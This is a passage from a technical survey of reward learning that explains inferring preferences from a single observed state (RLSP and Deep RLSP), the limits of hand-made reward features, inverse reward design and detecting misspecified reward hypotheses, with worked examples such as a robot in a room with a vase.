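Both papers assume that someone has already named the relevant values and that people broadly agree on what each one means. In the first paper's example, people may disagree about fairness because some understand it as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work. The firefighters, drivers and car users were all simulated, and their preferences were linear, as the methods assume. A related method has learned from real people's preferences, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions.

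## Values inferred from the state people leave behind: a method before and after scaling

Inverse reinforcement learning needs recordings of people at work, and methods based on questions need people to answer them. A robot that enters the vase room for the first time has neither, but it can see that the vase is whole. If people have lived there for months, and the shortest way to the door crosses the vase's square, they must have been walking round it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which infers a reward function from a single state, the one in which the robot starts work.

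The state people leave behind is most informative about what an agent should leave alone. Designers easily forget to mention a vase, for example, because it is already in the condition everybody wants. The first version of RLSP ran only in small grid worlds with hand-coded features. A second version, from 2021, replaced several of the parts that had limited it to these settings.

### The evidence in an unbroken vase

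RLSP treats the room as the end of a run of T steps by a person who was pursuing an unknown reward θ·φ(s). Call the states of that run s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The robot sees only s_T, and the probability of that state is a sum over all the pasts that end in it:

p(s_T | θ) = Σ p(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) … P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

The sum covers every starting state and every sequence of actions and states in between. The policy π comes from the maximum causal entropy model, in which a person usually takes good actions and occasionally worse ones. RLSP searches for the weights θ that make the observed state most probable.

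Suppose the owner of the vase room values reaching the door at 10 and can either walk straight over the vase or take the detour over the bare floor. The next table gives the probability that the vase is still whole if she chooses her route separately for each crossing.

| Her view of a broken vase | Weight | Whole after one crossing | Whole after five crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it broken | 2 | 0.2% | Practically 0 |
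| She does not mind | 0 | 20% | 0.03% |
| She minds | −2 | 97% | 86% |

If the robot thought the last two rows equally likely beforehand, one crossing makes the row in which she minds about five times as likely as the other. Five crossings make it about 2,700 times as likely. A carpet that shows no footprints, however, looks the same whatever she thinks of people walking on it.

RLSP adjusts the weights by comparing the pasts that fit the observation with the model's predictions. At a weight of 0, the model predicts a vase total of 1.95 per crossing, but the total is 0 in every past that leaves the vase whole. The gradient is therefore −1.95, and the weight falls. As with visitors who never break the vase, the data set no lower limit on the weight, so Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior that makes weights far from 0 improbable. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the best weight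 is −0.84 after one crossing and −1.40 after five.

### How dynamic programming handles the pasts

The number of possible pasts grows exponentially with T, but RLSP does not list them one by one. Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so the algorithm can merge them and keep one probability for each state at each time:

pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ pₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s and a.

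In the vase room this takes 120 products per step and 2,400 for a past of twenty moves.

The gradient needs two more quantities. The first is Fₜ(s), the feature totals that the person can expect to collect from state s at time t until the end. RLSP computes it backwards from the last step. It then works out how far each action changes those totals compared with the person's average action:

gₜ(s, a) = φ(s) + E[Fₜ₊₁(s′)] − Fₜ(s).

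The second quantity, Gₜ(s), adds up these differences over all pasts that lead to s, with each past weighted by its probability. It starts at zero and moves forward in time:

Gₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) πₜ(a | s) [pₜ(s) gₜ(s, a) + Gₜ(s)].

Dividing G by p at the observed state gives the gradient of ln p(s_T | θ), which is an average over the histories that end in that state.

This removes the exponential growth with T but leaves the growth with |S|. F and G each hold one number per feature for every state, so a longer feature list adds some work. In the grid with twenty objects and 22 features, each gradient step over a past of twenty moves takes about 3.9 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or more than six minutes at a billion per second. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling many possible weights to see how uncertain the answer was, but this was slower and noisier.

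### Five worlds and their features

To test RLSP, Shah and colleagues built worlds in which the designer's specified reward leaves out part of the true one. A person called Alice acts first. The robot then sees the result, infers her reward and plans with the sum

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_specified.

The features in this table were all programmed by hand.

| World | What the specified reward omits | Features |
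|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | The vase on the way to the purple door | Number of broken vases, standing on a carpet, each door location |
| Toy train | The vase, and a train that breaks if stepped on | The same, plus whether the train is broken and each possible train location |
| Apple collection | Everything, since the specified reward is zero | Apples in baskets, apples on trees, carrying an apple, each location of the agent |
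| Batteries | In the hard version, keeping the train running | Number of batteries, whether the train runs, each train location, each door location |
| Far-away vase | A vase that was nowhere near Alice's route | Includes the number of broken vases |

Some of these features are less compact than a count of broken vases. The apple world has one feature for every place where the agent can stand, so the number of features grows with the map, and that part of the reward is effectively a lookup table.

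Shah and colleagues compared four robots. One followed the specified reward alone. Another also paid a penalty for any difference between the current features and those it first observed. A third used relative reachability, a measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an action if it makes other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. This measure requires known dynamics but no hand-made features. The fourth used RLSP, with Alice's starting state provided as an input in these results.

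| World | Specified reward | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
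| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is and the train's location is one of the features. RLSP gives no weight to the train's location, since no preference about it would help explain the final state. A designer can therefore include features that turn out not to matter, which is an advantage over setting every weight by hand, but still has to include the ones that do.

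In the apple world, the basket is empty when Alice starts and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers that she likes apples in baskets and dislikes them on trees, so the robot harvests more. In the battery world, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running. RLSP infers that Alice wants a running train and also that she dislikes batteries, because a single state is hardly enough to tell the two explanations apart. Either preference leads the robot to put the remaining battery into the train. Both penalties apply to using up that battery, so a robot with either one leaves it alone unless the task reward outweighs the penalty.

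RLSP fails to protect the far-away vase because Alice had no reason to go near it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gives it a weight close to zero. The robot's goal lies on the other side of the vase, and the robot drives straight over it. Both penalties protect this vase without any knowledge of Alice. In a real house, many fragile things stand where nobody walks but a robot may have to go.

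Assuming less about Alice fixes this case. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior over where she started. Some of her possible routes now led past the vase, so the intact vase became evidence about her preferences, and the robot avoided it. The uniform prior also corrected a mistake in the first room, where RLSP had inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets because most of her possible routes crossed one. However, the inferred penalty for a broken vase became smaller, because in many of the new possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break it.

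### What the robot has to know about the past

The designer also has to give RLSP a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. If T is too small, many different goals could explain the observed state, so the robot learns little. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But the robot gets worse at identifying tasks. For example, if Alice has collected only two apples in a hundred steps, she must not care much about apples. In the battery world, the only explanation over a hundred steps is that Alice waited until the 98th to put a battery in the train, which fits no sensible reward. When T was wrong, performance fell gradually towards that of the specified reward alone.

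The model also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot delivered the day before she moves house could wrongly infer that she likes a living room full of boxes.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions of known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic, but say both are necessary when the only evidence is one state. Without knowing the dynamics, a robot cannot distinguish what people caused from what happened by itself. If its model omits that dust settles on vases, a dusty vase looks like something people worked for. Even with a correct model, RLSP misses preferences that nobody has to act on. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not work to put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

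A robot that follows only the inferred reward usually does best by doing nothing, because Alice's actions led to the observed state and the inferred reward therefore tends to rank that state very highly. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The λ-weighted sum of the inferred and specified rewards is a simple workaround, and Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared. The two rewards can still conflict, since Alice presumably gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. Centring the prior for her reward on the specified reward performed about as well as the sum. In the dissertation, Shah proposes treating the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot revises as it interacts with her.

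### Sampling the past with neural networks

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), an article for general readers, explains how the second version, Deep RLSP, avoids the enumeration. Deep RLSP samples a few likely pasts and uses learned models for most of what RLSP computes exactly or takes as given.

| Part | RLSP | Deep RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| Features φ | Programmed for each world | Learned by a variational autoencoder |
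| Alice's policy | Soft value iteration over all states | A network trained by deep reinforcement learning |
| Steps into the past | Exact sum over all pasts | Samples from two learned inverse models |
| Steps into the future | Known transition table | A simulator |
| Reward | Linear in φ | Linear in φ |

Simulating the past requires two networks that work backwards. Given a state, the inverse policy outputs the action that probably led to it. The inverse dynamics model then outputs the state in which the person took that action. If the owner is standing at the door of the vase room, the inverse policy may output "right", and the inverse dynamics model then puts her one square to the left. Repeating the two steps simulates a past of any length.

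The algorithm also runs the current policy forwards from the states where the simulated pasts begin. It compares the feature totals of the two sets of runs:

gradient ≈ average total of φ in the backward runs − average total of φ in the forward runs.

If every move has only one outcome, this is the same gradient that RLSP computes, apart from sampling and model errors. When chance affects the outcome, the exact gradient has a third term that corrects for good or bad luck. In the vase room, backward runs that start from an intact vase can never contain a broken one. If eight of ten forward runs break the vase, the vase's part of the gradient is 0 − 0.8 × 2.439 = −1.95, which matches the exact calculation. Another ten runs might include seven or nine breakages and give a different estimate.

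The paper *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) adds a horizon that grows during training, so the algorithm simulates short pasts first and longer ones later. Errors accumulate because each backward step takes the previous step's output as its input, and a long past is of little use while the reward and the policy are still poor.

The data for the features and the inverse dynamics can come from an agent that acts at random, with no human input. The inverse policy is harder to keep up to date, because the action that probably led to a state depends on what the person wanted. The algorithm therefore has to train the inverse policy on runs of the current policy, which must itself be updated as the reward changes. Deep RLSP thus still repeats the planning as the weights change, but uses deep reinforcement learning instead of value iteration.

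A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a state into a short list of numbers with some random noise, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the state from that list. Deep RLSP uses the list as φ(s), so nobody has to name the features. However, the encoder is trained to keep whatever helps the decoder reconstruct the state. A small vase makes up little of the state of a large room, so the list could omit it even if its owner values it highly.

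### Why the reward stayed linear

Deep RLSP uses neural networks for most of its parts, but not for the reward, because a single observed state gives too little information to learn a reward network. A network could assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state. This would explain the observation as well as any reward could, by implying that Alice ended up in that state because it was the only one she wanted.

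Such a reward is useless to the robot. In the vase room, it would reward only the exact state in which Alice stood at the door and the vase was whole. If the robot had to work at the other end of the room, it would get 0 whether or not the vase was broken. A table with one free weight per state has the same defect.

Shared features avoid this because one weight applies in many states. A linear reward also rises or falls steadily along each feature, so it cannot peak at a state in the middle of the range. Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations has the same problem, but a long recording at least shows many states and the choices between them.

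The features therefore have to come from a source other than the observed state. In RLSP the designer wrote them, and in Deep RLSP they are learned from the random agent's experience. Using random data means that nobody has to program the features by hand, but the single observed state still cannot show whether they include the things that matter.

### Running and balancing from one state

The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots have continuous joint positions and velocities, so their states cannot be listed in a table. The experimenters used the true reward to train agents to walk, run or hop, then gave Deep RLSP one or a few states from those agents' runs. Lindner and Shah report that their two main test robots, the two-legged Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper, learned to move forward but did not perform as well as agents trained on the true reward.

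Lindner and Shah cite an earlier method that needed people to make 750 comparisons between video clips to learn a reward for the running Cheetah. Obtaining one state takes far less work than that if the state already exists, as it does in a tidy house, but in these experiments a trained agent had to produce it first.

Running is also an easier test than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state includes velocities. A single state from a running Cheetah already shows that it is moving forward and how fast. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* tested a simplified method, AverageFeatures, that skips the simulated past and rewards the agent for having features like those of the observed states. It did surprisingly well and beat the full algorithm on some tasks, but it failed badly on the inverted pendulum, where an agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart. GAIL, a standard imitation method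 that received the actions as well as the states, did well only on the pendulum. The running tasks are therefore stronger evidence for the learned features than for reconstructing the past.

Further tests used skills that are hard to describe in a reward function, such as a Cheetah balancing on its front leg. An algorithm called DADS had discovered these skills without any reward. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of the balancing pose from a single state. There was no true reward to measure success, so the researchers judged videos. Lindner and Shah admit that the Cheetah does not balance particularly well and that its head sometimes touches the ground.

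The experimenters gave Deep RLSP the predefined features in the grid worlds, so those tests could not show whether an autoencoder would have found "number of broken vases" by itself. Lindner and Shah call the method very promising for safety constraints such as not breaking vases, but their project concentrated on imitation.

Deep RLSP no longer needs a list of all states, an exact sum over the past or, in MuJoCo, programmed features, but it still needs a simulator for the forward runs and data that cover the relevant situations. An agent that moves at random may explore a Cheetah's joints well enough, but in a kitchen it might take a very long time to discover what happens to a pan left on the stove. The method also assumes that the robot can observe the complete state, but in a house a vase may be hidden behind a door. Lindner and Shah think their simple feature learning and supervised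 training are unlikely to work for much bigger environments or real robots, and they hope that better learned models of the world will help.

They also point out that the "human" and the "robot" in these experiments were the same agent. The robot could use the policy that the algorithm had inferred for the human. A household robot has a different body and different tasks from a human, so it would need the reward in a form that still applies to them.

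### Later work on single states

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating the observed state as something people have chosen from all possible states. Its formula averages the reward over the pasts that lead to a state, whereas RLSP adds up the probabilities of those pasts, so the results can differ. If the owner does not mind a broken vase and has two equally good detours, the sum gives a 33 per cent chance that the vase survives one crossing, because there are two ways to spare it. The average gives 20 per cent, the same as with one detour. The new formula makes it easier to combine a state with demonstrations or corrections. Computing it exactly takes no less computation, since it still covers all the pasts and has to compare all the states.

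Work on a related problem sharply reduced the number of possible pasts that must be simulated. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people guess somebody's goal from a single picture. An earlier program by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated walks from the entrances of a 7-by-7 grid and discarded every walk that missed the square where the person was standing. It needed more than 300,000 walks for each possible goal. Chandra and colleagues' method starts at the observed square and traces paths backwards, as graphics programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp. It gave results of comparable quality with ten samples per goal.

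The algorithm samples earlier positions more often if a person with that goal would probably have come from them, then corrects the estimate for this bias. At each step it may stop at random, again with a correction, so nobody has to set the length of the past in advance. It plans only from states that its samples reach. In three studies, its estimates matched those of human participants.

Unlike Deep RLSP, this algorithm uses the known transitions and needs no learned inverse models. Its task is also easier, because the person in the grid wants one of three gems, so the program compares three goals and doesn't have to learn feature weights. This kind of backward sampling could greatly reduce the computation needed to simulate the past, but it would not supply a missing feature.

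Research on tidying robots also infers preferences from the state of a home. *My House, My Rules* (2021) introduces NeatNet, which condenses how a person has arranged their home into a list of numbers that describes their taste. It then predicts where they would put a new object, based on how people with similar lists arranged their homes. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combines the current arrangement with earlier observations of the same user putting things away. NeatNet uses examples from other people's homes instead of simulating the past, so it needs no hand-written reward features and no model of how objects move. But a method that learns only from finished arrangements cannot directly distinguish a book that somebody left on the floor from one that fell there.

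## What a fixed list of features cannot express

Deep RLSP replaced most parts of the original method with neural networks, but like most methods that infer values from behaviour, it kept a reward of the form θ·φ(s), a weighted sum of state features. If the feature list φ leaves out a value, a robot using this kind of reward cannot learn that value later, even if it observes more behaviour.

### Two routes with equal totals

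Suppose the designer of the vase room lists only the door and the carpet as features. The owner takes her usual detour over the bare floor and reaches the door on her sixth move. The robot can also reach it on its sixth move by going down, right and back up, then straight on over the vase. Neither route touches the carpet.

| Route | Door | Carpet | Broken vase (not on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
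| Round by the bare floor | 0.590 | 0 | 0 |
| Six moves, over the vase | 0.590 | 0 | 1.976 |

The difference between the two returns is θ·(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the routes' totals of the listed features. Those totals are equal, so the difference is 0 for every θ. Demonstrations influence the reward only through θ, so a thousand more recordings of the owner walking round the vase would leave the routes tied. Asking her to compare the two routes would not help either, because the usual model of such comparisons depends only on the difference in return. It predicts that she will choose each route half the time, even if she has chosen the same one a hundred times in a row.

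Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would not help either. The listed features have the same values at every step of the two routes, so any function of them gives both routes the same reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) stress in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, no matter how expressive the function that combines them. A method that copies people's actions state by state, such as ethics shaping, could still avoid breaking the vase, but only in states where people had shown it what to do.

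Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, turned the argument into a bound. The expert's reward is linear in one list of features and the learner works with another, which may simply be shorter. In that case their "teaching risk" ρ is the length of the missing part of the expert's weight vector, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. If the learner matches the expert's totals on its own list to within ε, its true performance differs from the expert's by less than

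ε + ρD,

where D is the largest distance between the full feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations reduce ε but leave ρD unchanged. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the case where ρ is 0.

With the owner's weights of (10, −2, −1), ρ is 0.98 if the list lacks the door, 0.20 if it lacks the vase and 0.10 if it lacks the carpet. A teacher who can add one feature should therefore add the most heavily weighted missing feature. Haug and colleagues propose repeatedly adding whichever feature lowers the risk most, but the teacher must know both her own weights and what the learner can perceive.

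They also show that demonstrating the best policy can be a poor way to teach. In a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads for the right-hand end and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy on the left spends the same amount of time in the middle cell, so the learner cannot tell the two apart and may adopt the worst behaviour. If the expert instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the worst imitation moves between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, which loses far less.

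In the vase room, the robot simply ignores whatever the list omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that omissions do more damage when attributes compete for a limited resource. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could still trade a little more of it for a listed one.

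In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each, or 20 in total. If none of them can fall below 0, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 for each and nothing for the other two, or 14.1 in total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss can grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. By contrast, a robot without a vase feature breaks only the vases in its way, because a vase does not compete with the door for anything.

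### When a listed feature stands in for a missing one

A feature list can be incomplete and still produce perfect behaviour for a while. If the vase stands on a small mat, and the list contains the door, the carpet and the mat, then any mat weight below −1.54 explains the owner's detours by making them better than the straight route. A robot that learns a weight of −2, for example, avoids the mat and therefore the vase, so no test in this room would reveal a fault.

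The owner moves the vase to the middle of the bottom row and leaves the mat where it was, so the straight route over the mat is now harmless. Because of the mat, the robot values the straight route at 5.49 and the bottom row at 5.90, so it takes the detour and runs over the vase. By the owner's weights, the detour is worth 0.33 and the straight route 7.29.

New recordings from the rearranged room would expose the mistake. There the owner walks straight across the mat, which implies a mat weight above −1.54, and no single weight fits both rooms. This conflict shows that the list lacks a feature, but not which one. If the list had included both the mat and the number of broken vases, the same recordings would have shown that the mat alone could not explain her detours.

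Trained agents make the same kind of mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Learned rewards can have the same problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports three benchmark tasks on which rewards learned from large amounts of preference data predicted new preferences accurately but still led to poor policies. One factor it examines is the presence of distractor features, which have no causal bearing on what people want.

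### Three failures and what data can do about them

An incomplete list is only one of the ways in which hand-made features can fail.

| Failure | Example | What more human data can do | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is missing | No count of broken vases | At best, reveal that no weights fit | A new feature |
| The reward combines the features wrongly | Wheel marks matter only if the wheels are wet | At best, reveal that no weights fit | A nonlinear reward, with enough data to train it |
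| The feature means nothing in the new environment | "Ghosts eaten" on a road | Teach weights for other features | A decision about what takes its place |

A weighted sum can fail even when the list of features is complete, as the wet wheels show. Let one feature be 1 when the wheels are wet and another be 1 when the robot is on the carpet. The owner minds neither by itself, so both weights must be 0. A wet robot on the carpet then also gets 0, although this is the one case she objects to. The designer can add the product of the two features as a third feature, or let a neural network combine them. Richer data can then correct the reward, because the list already contained the necessary information, but the amount of data needed grows. Twenty-two features that are each 0 or 1 have about 4.2 million combinations, and a fully flexible reward could give each one a different value.

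The Pac-Man feature "ghosts eaten in this step" loses its meaning in a driving task. It is always 0 on a road, so its large negative weight has no effect. Recordings of drivers could teach the agent weights for pedestrians and speed, but not how a pedestrian relates to a ghost. The rule against eating ghosts was arbitrary, so perhaps nothing should carry over to driving. "Broken vases" is a more serious example, because an owner who cares about her vases presumably cares about her plates too.

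A designer could write a broader feature, such as "damaged property", that would still make sense in a kitchen, but it would need new code to detect damage there. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more general version of the problem. An agent may specify its goal in terms of the entities in its model of the world, and if it replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

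### Treating a written reward as evidence

A robot cannot know which features its designer forgot, but it may know where she tested it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this to make the robot doubt its own reward function. They treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, and assume only that it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects in the training environment. Then

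P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w.

The designer might have tested the robot before the room had a vase. She gave the door a weight of 10, the carpet −1 and broken vases 0. Without a vase in the room, every vase weight leads to the same behaviour, so her 0 is no evidence about vases. The robot might then assign equal probability to vase weights of −2, 0 and 2.

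| Route | Weight −2 | Weight 0 | Weight 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the vase | 2.41 | 7.29 | 12.17 | 7.29 | 2.41 |
| Round by the bare floor | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |

A robot that is unsure whether breaking the vase is good or bad still breaks it when maximising average reward, because the possible gains and losses from breaking it cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour.

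Computing the probabilities exactly is impractical because it requires comparing w̃ with every other reward the designer could have written, and planning for each one. One approximation compares w̃ with a random sample of rewards. Another treats the robot's behaviour under w̃ as β demonstrations and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid world with grass, dirt, target squares and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The designer never thought of lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered the lava.

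| What the written reward is based on | How lava appears | Result of inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Its own indicator, unused in training | Avoids the lava |
| Two sensors that always agreed in training | Grass to one sensor, target to the other | Enters the lava less often than a robot that takes the reward literally |
| 50 raw numbers for each square | An unfamiliar set of numbers | Mostly avoids the lava |
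| A classifier for grass, dirt and target | One of the three known terrains | Much harder for every method |

The version with raw numbers is the most convincing, because nobody had programmed a feature for lava. The designer fitted her reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. Lava had a different pattern of numbers, so many rewards that matched on the known terrains differed on lava, and the robot therefore avoided it. In the version with the classifier, there was a fair chance that at least one lava square on the map would be mistaken for a target. The designer's reward was also no longer a linear function of the raw numbers, which made the inference harder.

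All of this depends on features that change when something unforeseen appears. If lava had produced the same numbers as dirt, every possible reward would have assigned them equal value, and the robot would have had no uncertainty about how they compared. Even when the features distinguish between terrains, a linear reward may be unable to use them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. In the paper's illustrations, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow light is red plus green, so a linear reward on the three values makes a target worth exactly as much as grass and lava together, which is worse than either one if both are bad.

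Worst-case planning also depends on how the designer codes a feature. If the vase feature counts whole vases instead of broken ones, with the same three possible weights, the worst case is −3.47 for the detour and 5.29 for the straight route, so the cautious robot goes straight and breaks the vase. Measuring each feature relative to its value at the start of the run makes the robot choose the detour again. In Lavaland, measuring relative to the totals seen in training worked best.

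A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) continues this work and still defines reward as a linear function of features specified in advance, whether hand-coded or learned by another method.

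### Noticing that no reward fits

A robot can also look for signs of a missing feature in what people do. The robot in the vase room has only the door and the carpet on its list, so it has no good explanation for the owner's detour. She would have taken the straight route if she liked the door, and stayed away if she disliked it. Haug and colleagues generalize this by proving that, under a smoothness assumption, the expert's best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent when the teaching risk is above 0.

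Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a test on this idea. Their model of people is the familiar one in which a route becomes more likely as its return rises:

P(route | θ, β) ∝ exp(β × return under θ).

Other methods fix β, which measures how consistently the person acts on the reward (at 0, her choices are random). Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the reward weights θ. If one of the rewards the robot considers explains what she does, the robot infers a high β for that reward. If none does, her behaviour looks like noise under all of them, and the robot infers a low β for each. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1, because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise leave the predictions unchanged.

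In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people demonstrated | On the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 people |
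| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every reward |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The third row shows the mat problem again. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. The last row shows that a hand-made feature can have the right name and still not measure what people mean by it. People lowered the cup gradually, but the feature rewarded lowering it at once.

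The second study used corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. A straight push towards the table lowers the cup efficiently, whereas a twist that happens to lower it slightly is inefficient and probably had some other purpose. The robot then updates its weights less when the push seems less likely to concern a listed feature.

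Twelve new participants corrected the arm in four tasks, without knowing which of two learning methods it was using. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Within each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly better final behaviour than a fixed β (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the feature was present, the two methods performed alike. Participants did not feel that either method understood the task better. This makes sense, because estimating β only kept the robot from learning something false, and the robot still could not learn to hold the cup upright.

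Bobu and colleagues point out that any model of human motives can be incomplete, even one with learned features. They expect this incompleteness to become harder to detect as the set of possible rewards grows, because a richer set can explain nearly any single correction. The robot would need many varied corrections before no single reward in the set could explain them all.

### Values that depend on other values

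Another criticism is that rewards represent what people value but not why. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she does not want the flu. A utility function can assign numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it cannot represent that she values the first because of the second. An agent that watches her may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It then cannot infer that she wants to avoid the flu, or predict her attitude to things she has never encountered, such as a scorpion in her bedroom.

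De Font-Reaulx proposes a network of causes in which the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other valued outcomes. If the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6. Once the flu dies out, being vaccinated is worth nothing, but an agent that had stored a reward of 6 for vaccination would still try to get her vaccinated.

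This objection is partly about which features are on the list. If the list contains "vaccinated" but not "has the flu", vaccination has to stand in for the flu, as the mat did for the vase. With both on the list, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent Miriam's reasons. The reward is −100 for the flu and 0 for vaccination, the transition probabilities capture how vaccination changes the risk, and planning derives the 6 from these. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that reinforcement learning with a model of the world has the basic tools for this.

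The rest of the objection applies equally to a neural network trained on raw observations, because it concerns separating basic values from their consequences. A robot that observes Miriam in only one place, at one level of risk, cannot tell whether she likes injections or dislikes flu, whatever its features. Observing her where the risk is different would help. The scorpion doesn't need its own feature if the list includes her health and the robot's model of the world includes stings. This shortens the list of values but requires a far better model of the world than any of the grid worlds needed. De Font-Reaulx presents the formula as a proposal, not a tested system.

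### The case for hand-made features

Despite these failures, people still write features by hand, mainly because demonstrations take people's time, which is scarce. A network that learns from raw observations has to discover the relevant features and their weights together, and many different rewards will fit the same few demonstrations. In a 2022 example from Bobu and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop. The robot might infer that she wants the cup upright or that she likes curved paths. Ruling out such explanations takes a large and varied set of demonstrations, whereas a robot that already has a feature for the distance to the laptop may need only one.

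Known features also make it easy to combine different kinds of evidence. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that if the reward is linear in the right features, a robot can find the weights by multiplying the probabilities of a person's demonstrations, corrections and rankings. They use a neural network instead because robots will meet tasks that nobody planned for, but designers can still add any known features to its input.

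Another advantage is that people can read the result. An owner who sees the weights (10, −2, −1) can object that two points is too small a penalty for breaking her vase. She has to know the units, and correlated features can still mislead her, as they did with the simulated drivers in Shanghai. But she can see that the list has no entry for the waxed corner, which would be very hard to discover from the weights of a neural network. A programmer can also test a feature by itself before any robot learns from it, for instance by checking that the count of broken vases is right in a hundred sample rooms.

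The guarantees are also easier to check, provided their assumptions hold. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and the bound ε + ρD both assume a linear reward. If the reward is a general neural network, matching average inputs does not ensure similar rewards, because two policies with nearly equal averages can earn very different rewards.

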